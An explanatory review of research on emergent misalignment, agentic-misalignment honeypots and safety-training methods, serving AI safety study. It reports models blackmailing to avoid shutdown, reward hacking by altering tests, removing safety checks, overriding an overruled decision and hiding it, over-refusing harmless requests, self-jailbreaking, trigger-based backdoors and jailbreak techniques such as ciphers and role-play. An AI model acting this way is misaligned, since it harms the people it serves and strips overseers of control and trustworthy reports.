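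In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the similarity came from the choice of training data, because the earlier datasets all consisted of people asking for advice. They computed directions for a wider range of data, including advice they had rewritten as computer code. Another dataset expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such tastes can also cause emergent misalignment.

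| Model | Training data behind the two directions | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
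| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The direction for medical advice is more similar to the direction for odd tastes in music than to the direction for the same medical advice in another format. Odd tastes in music are harmless, so training data can produce this kind of change without involving harm.

Li and colleagues also tried ablation. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating the direction from that training lowered the rate to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.3%. This is strong evidence against one interchangeable direction, at least in that model.

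A difference between the two directions doesn't rule out a shared component. Models trained on code often answer in code, so their misaligned and aligned answers may differ partly in format. As with the harm probes, a large difference in style can hide what two directions have in common. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in GPT-4o after training on either code or advice, which suggests that the two kinds of training had some shared effect in that model.

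### Closer questions, worse answers

Li and colleagues propose that the damage spreads mainly to questions that resemble the training data. They took 822 real user questions that a model could answer harmfully and measured each one's distance from the bad training prompts, using activations from before the bad training:

distance = 1 − cos(activation on the question, average activation on the training prompts)

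GPT-5.4 then scored how harmful the trained models' answers were. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the training.

That correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single question. Li and colleagues calculated it from the averages of groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances, which removes much of the variation between questions, and they reported the layer where it was strongest. Zhang and colleagues made predictions for individual questions and also found that the bad behaviour spread unevenly. From a model's activations before the bad training, they could explain 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its later answers were. Part of the pattern predated the bad training, since questions that the purely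 pretrained model answered worse also tended to get worse answers afterwards, though this correlation averaged only about 0.3.

The format of a question also affects how misaligned the answers are. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers, using continuations written by a model that had been told to be evil. The trained model was most misaligned when they worded a question to look like the training prompts. Asking the insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template also raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in models that had seemed unaffected when asked the plain questions.

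When Li and colleagues rewrote training data in another format, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. It fell both when they turned advice into code and when they turned code into advice. If similarity to the conversational test questions fully explained the effect, turning code into advice should have raised misalignment. The rewriting may also have weakened the data in some other way.

A single general character can produce bad answers that become less likely as questions get further from the training, without separate habits for every context. In the invented example, the general character's push was equally strong on every question. If the character is only a quarter as active on a distant question, its push there falls from 3.76 to 0.94.

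Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation because distance and harm were almost uncorrelated on average (−0.08) in models that were simply instructed to be evil. But the models varied widely. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after training on insecure code, while in Gemma it was strongly positive with the instruction. An instruction also accompanies every question, whereas a persona learned in training may activate more strongly in some contexts than in others. The comparison is therefore evidence against a complete change of character, but not against a persona that depends on context.

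### Repairs that may not reach everywhere

Good behaviour might also spread from narrow training. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and retrained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

Those figures overstate the repair. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so it had kept more of that habit than of the broader bad behaviour, which had largely gone. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original levels when the retraining ended.

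In Rao and colleagues' first experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign the model, and more bad training then failed to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad training could misalign the model again. This is a further reason for caution, because it shows that a change in style can look like a change in values. It doesn't overturn the OpenAI result, which used a different model and different data.

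A repaired model may also look safe only because the test covers too little. Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by altering the tests that checked their code. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Both models scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, which is made of conversational questions. Yet they were more likely than honest versions to answer confidently when they lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. The toxic persona feature was also more active in the cheating version of GPT-4o. Li and colleagues list a 2025 study of reward hacking by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic as a demonstration of emergent misalignment.

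A model can misbehave across many subjects but only in certain contexts. Betley and colleagues report that fine-tuning can produce models that misbehave only when the user's message contains a particular trigger, such as a specific word. An ordinary test without the trigger would miss the problem. Training meant to repair a model might accidentally have the same effect if it teaches the model to behave well only in situations that resemble the repair training. A 2026 paper by Jan Dubiński, Betley and others describes this risk in its subtitle, "common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers".

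## What makes safety training reach new situations

Developers can't write a training example for every situation a model will encounter, so they depend on safety training carrying over to situations unlike the ones it covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic found that its safety training had not carried over, and which changes helped.

The problem appeared in tests of Claude models as agents. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described controlled simulations with fictional people, in which models from several developers did serious harm to protect themselves or their goals. In the best-known case, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use for blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Such tests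 are honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model with an unethical way to reach its goal. They measure whether a model avoids causing harm itself, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

### A gap in Claude's training

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered these situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third. Nearly all the safety data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. Much of the pretraining text about AI is science fiction, so when Claude faced a dilemma as an agent, it may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would.

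To test this, the researchers changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. This fits the evidence from role-play that harmlessness is partly a trait of the character a model plays. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so departing from that character explains only part of the behaviour.

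The researchers also argue that if rewards in training had caused the problem, more reinforcement learning should have made it worse, but in their experiments it made the models behave better. This is evidence against the first explanation, but it is little evidence either way about the second, because they trained only on tasks aimed at harmlessness and not on tasks aimed at other abilities.

### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

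Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypot tests and kept only the responses in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these examples lowered its average misalignment rate across three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to only 15%.

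They then got much better results by training on new responses, which they generated with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The model again resisted every honeypot, but now it tended to explain its ethical reasons instead of just ignoring the unethical option.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misalignment rate |
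|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Close to the test, right action only | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Close to the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Close to the test, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data differ most from the test. In these conversations the *user* faces a dilemma, such as whether to let a power grid's automated defences act with less human approval, and Claude gives advice. Claude has no tools and no goal of its own to protect. Training on three million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test and included reasons.

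Putting the model in the role of adviser was not enough. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training. They conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions and the rewriting also changed the answers in other ways, such as how readily Claude deferred to people.

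The near-test data also failed to improve results on a broader automated assessment that the training had not targeted, although they lowered the honeypot scores. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of that assessment. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. After training on near-test scenarios, it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both trained on near-test scenarios, so their scores are weak evidence of how far their good behaviour extends.

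The advice result is the most informative about whether harmlessness is one concept or many pieces. If Claude had entirely separate habits for talking and acting, advice given in conversation could not have changed what it did with tools. Plain demonstrations had only a weak effect, which shows that a model can also learn good behaviour that hardly carries over even to similar scenarios.

### Documents and stories about a better AI

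If Claude had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, changing that should help. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by taking models that had only been pretrained, training them on additional text written by language models, and then giving them a small amount of ordinary chat training. One set of this text contained 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave as the constitution describes. Misalignment fell significantly, even though none of the stories dealt specifically with blackmail or the other honeypots.

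A larger collection combined stories with imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. It lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% when it emphasized positive stories. These figures are not comparable with the 22% and 1% above, which are averages across three tests of a finished model.

The researchers don't know which qualities of the stories matter. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism or staying calm in difficult conversations, and described its inner reasoning. The researchers suspect that these features help, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well.

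A model could also learn to recite the constitution without following it. Models that recalled it better tended to resort to blackmail less often, which suggests that they had absorbed some of it. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Such a model has learned what its character believes without fully adopting the character, and a situation that weakens the link between the model and the character could bring back the old behaviour.

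### Tools that nobody needed

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary harmful requests and jailbreaks in chat form and added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, without changing the user's message. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present. Mixing these versions into reinforcement learning still made the honeypot scores improve faster.

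The post's introduction describes the reduction in misalignment as substantial, but its results section calls the improvement "small but significant", which is the safer reading. The researchers added the tools and the new system prompts together, so the improvement may not have come from the tools. Even a small effect is interesting because Claude learned nothing about what is harmful from the added text. The text probably helped by making refusal depend less on whether the prompt looked like a plain chat.

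### New tests for the repaired models

All this evidence comes from a developer that used its own tests to study its own models, mostly small and medium-sized versions of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why the methods work, and that other companies' models might respond differently. Their tests also don't cover most of the contexts where refusal breaks down, such as ciphers, images and low-resource languages.

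Later tests found new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory where the agent had already objected to an experiment and the project lead had overruled the objection. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11. Both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them.

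Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted this scenario partly in response to how Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved, so the rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in normal use. The agent's objection concerned the welfare of the model under study, and Claude acted on that concern beyond its authority, which doesn't look like a simple absence of principles. Teaching a model to care about reasons does not by itself teach it when to leave a decision to others. The Mythos 5 incident took place two months after Anthropic published its account of the repairs.

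### Reasoning from written rules

OpenAI had tried teaching rules and reasoning together in 2024. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which it used for its o-series of reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy along with each prompt, and collect answers whose written reasoning refers to the policy.
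3. Remove the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason from it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the policy scores the answers.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble Anthropic's later use of temporary instructions. In both cases, the model produces better answers with help and then learns to produce them without it.

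OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, identifies that the user wants to evade the police, and recalls the relevant policy. It then refuses. Putting the request into plain words before applying the policy makes the model less likely to misunderstand it or fail to recognize it as harmful. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that its safety generalized strongly to unfamiliar situations. The announcement gives no separate figures for encoded or non-English prompts, so the example shows that the method can work on a cipher but not how often it does.

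The LessWrong post *On Deliberative Alignment* welcomed the results but pointed out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests had targeted models that didn't reason in this way. Past-tense questions succeeded against o1-preview, an early model in the same series, which supports that caution. The post also argues that the method helps a model that already has good aims follow a written rulebook, but does not supply those aims.

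Later work supports the idea that reasoning can bring out knowledge that ordinary refusal training leaves unused. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, generated several answers to each unfamiliar jailbreak and kept the best. Safety improved considerably as the number of answers grew, and they conclude that the models had enough safety knowledge but did not apply it consistently. That test is generous, however. If a model gives a safe answer with probability p, the chance of at least one safe answer in N attempts is

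1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.2 and N = 16, this is 97%, so a model that usually complies could look almost perfectly safe. A more useful result in practice is that models that learned to reason through each request using guidelines generalized better to unfamiliar attacks than models that only learned to refuse.

Reasoning can also make models less safe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that after benign training on mathematics or code, reasoning models used their reasoning to bypass their safety training. One strategy was to assume, without evidence, that the user had innocent aims. Mythos 5 similarly persuaded itself that its victim was simulated.

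### The same answer with and without the disguise

Consistency training uses good behaviour a model already has. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired plain harmful requests with versions placed inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version. They then trained the model to answer the jailbreak version with the refusal it had given to the plain request.

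For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this lowered the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model refuse substantially more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. After training, the model answered 75.5% of such requests. The researchers expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help, but they did not test this.

They also tried to make the model's internal processing consistent. This version of the training reduces

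L = average of ‖h(jailbreak version) − h(plain version)‖²

where h is the residual stream, and the average runs over every layer and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. In Gemini it left more jailbreaks working (38.1% across two test sets, compared with 5.7% for training on answers), but the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests.

The two methods changed models in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on answers to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, made the activations for paired prompts less alike even as the answers became more consistent. A model can therefore learn to respond similarly to two versions of a request without representing them similarly, so consistent refusals after such training are not evidence of a single concept of harm.

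Training on fixed answers may also teach a model the wording of its examples. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model write its own response to the jailbreak version at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which saw only the plain request, then scored each token:

δ = log(probability from the model in training) − log(probability from the frozen copy)

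Training reduces δ. Suppose the model, given the jailbreak, assigns the opening word "Sure" a probability of 0.8, while the copy, given the plain request, assigns it 0.01. Then δ = log 80, or about 4.4, and training makes "Sure" much less likely. Training therefore corrects the mistakes the model currently makes, which a fixed set of answers can't do.

The researchers trained three models on only 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. They also trained a separate attacker against each defended model. The models resisted nearly 99% of the attacks, clearly more than after training on fixed answers, and mostly kept their other abilities. But the training and the basic test both used jailbreaks from PAIR, the automated rewording method. Handling new requests that are reworded in a similar way is easier than handling requests in a new language or medium.

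Both studies assume that the added context is irrelevant, which is not always true of fictional and professional settings. Han and colleagues give a model's refusal to write a film scene about a scam as an example of success, though many people would consider the request legitimate. Consistency training also can't help if the model answers the plain request, since it would then learn to be consistently unsafe.

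Han and colleagues applied the same procedure to a different problem, in which a model knows a safety fact but doesn't mention it when a situation calls for it. The frozen copy saw the fact, and the model in training did not. They tested the procedure on different areas of safety from those used in training. In all three models, it did at least as well as training on fixed answers. This comes close to fixing recognition failures, because the model learns to use relevant knowledge without a reminder.

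### Whether the gains last

Safety training that reaches new situations is of little use if later training erases it. Earlier studies of chat models found that later training often erases it, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested agents instead, using 144 simulated tasks. Most were legitimate requests with hidden risks, such as an instruction to raise a patient's dose by an unspecified amount.

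All 19 open models in the study did poorly on safety, although their developers had given at least the four main ones safety training. They usually acted at the first opportunity without looking for missing information. Plaut therefore trained those four, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

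where S_both is the safety score after both stages, and S_help and S_safe are the scores after training for helpfulness alone and for safety alone. With invented scores of 2.4, 1.4 and 2.6, persistence would be 1.0/1.2, or 83%. The actual average was 84%, and it ranged from 64% to about 100% depending on the model and settings.

When safety training came after helpfulness training, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived. The helpfulness training may have been weak, which Plaut doubts but has not ruled out. Across all the training runs, safer models were also less helpful, even though the training data included examples that were both safe and helpful. Part of what lasted from safety training may therefore have been general caution.

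Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude models that behaved better than others at the start of reinforcement learning continued to do so throughout. This was a mild test, because the training was itself meant to make the models harmless. Harmful training is a much harder test, and it easily undid HARC's coupling of recognition and refusal.

### Which remedy suits which failure

These methods and those described earlier offer three remedies: training in more contexts, strengthening the link from recognition to refusal, and teaching principles. Which one helps depends on which step toward refusal fails. The table applies the earlier formula for the attack success rate, c(1 − re), to two invented contexts. The model understands everything in both (c = 1), so only recognition (*r*) and enforcement (*e*) affect the rate.

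| Invented context | Success rate now | If the model refused all it recognized | If the model recognized all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement (r = 0.9, e = 0.5) | 55% | 10% | 50% |
| Weak recognition (r = 0.2, e = 0.9) | 82% | 80% | 10% |

A perfect link between the harmfulness signal and refusal would almost solve the problem in the first context and barely change it in the second. This matches the results in practice. HARC worked well against role-play, which leaves the signal in place, and much less well against CodeAttack, which suppresses it. Recalibrating refusal in low-resource languages also helped where a usable signal remained.

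Training in more contexts can repair both recognition and enforcement, because it rewards the right response whichever of the two was missing. But its effects don't reliably extend to contexts it leaves out. Training on word answers did not stop models from marking harmful locations in images, and text-only refusal training reduced harmful tool calls reliably in only some models. Results in one context also don't show developers where else to train. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that translation raised the attack success rate on Olmo from 0% to 13.7% on one test, while Llama was most vulnerable in English. More coverage can also make models less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, where they trained three open models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. A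 model can also learn to refuse requests because of their form instead of their harm, as seems to have happened with past-tense training.

Principles are most useful when there are no examples to follow and the model has to work out for itself that an action would be harmful. They can address recognition failures that the other two remedies miss, and the advice experiment suggests that they also affect what a model does after it recognizes the harm. They are less reliable when a model has a strong reason to finish a task, because it can use the same reasoning to justify going ahead.

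None of the three directly fixes a comprehension failure. A model that can't read a cipher can learn only to refuse everything written in it. Reasoning helps if the model can decode the request but doesn't do so immediately. Otherwise, the failure does little harm until a more capable model can read the request. That model's developers then need to test recognition and enforcement in that context for the first time.
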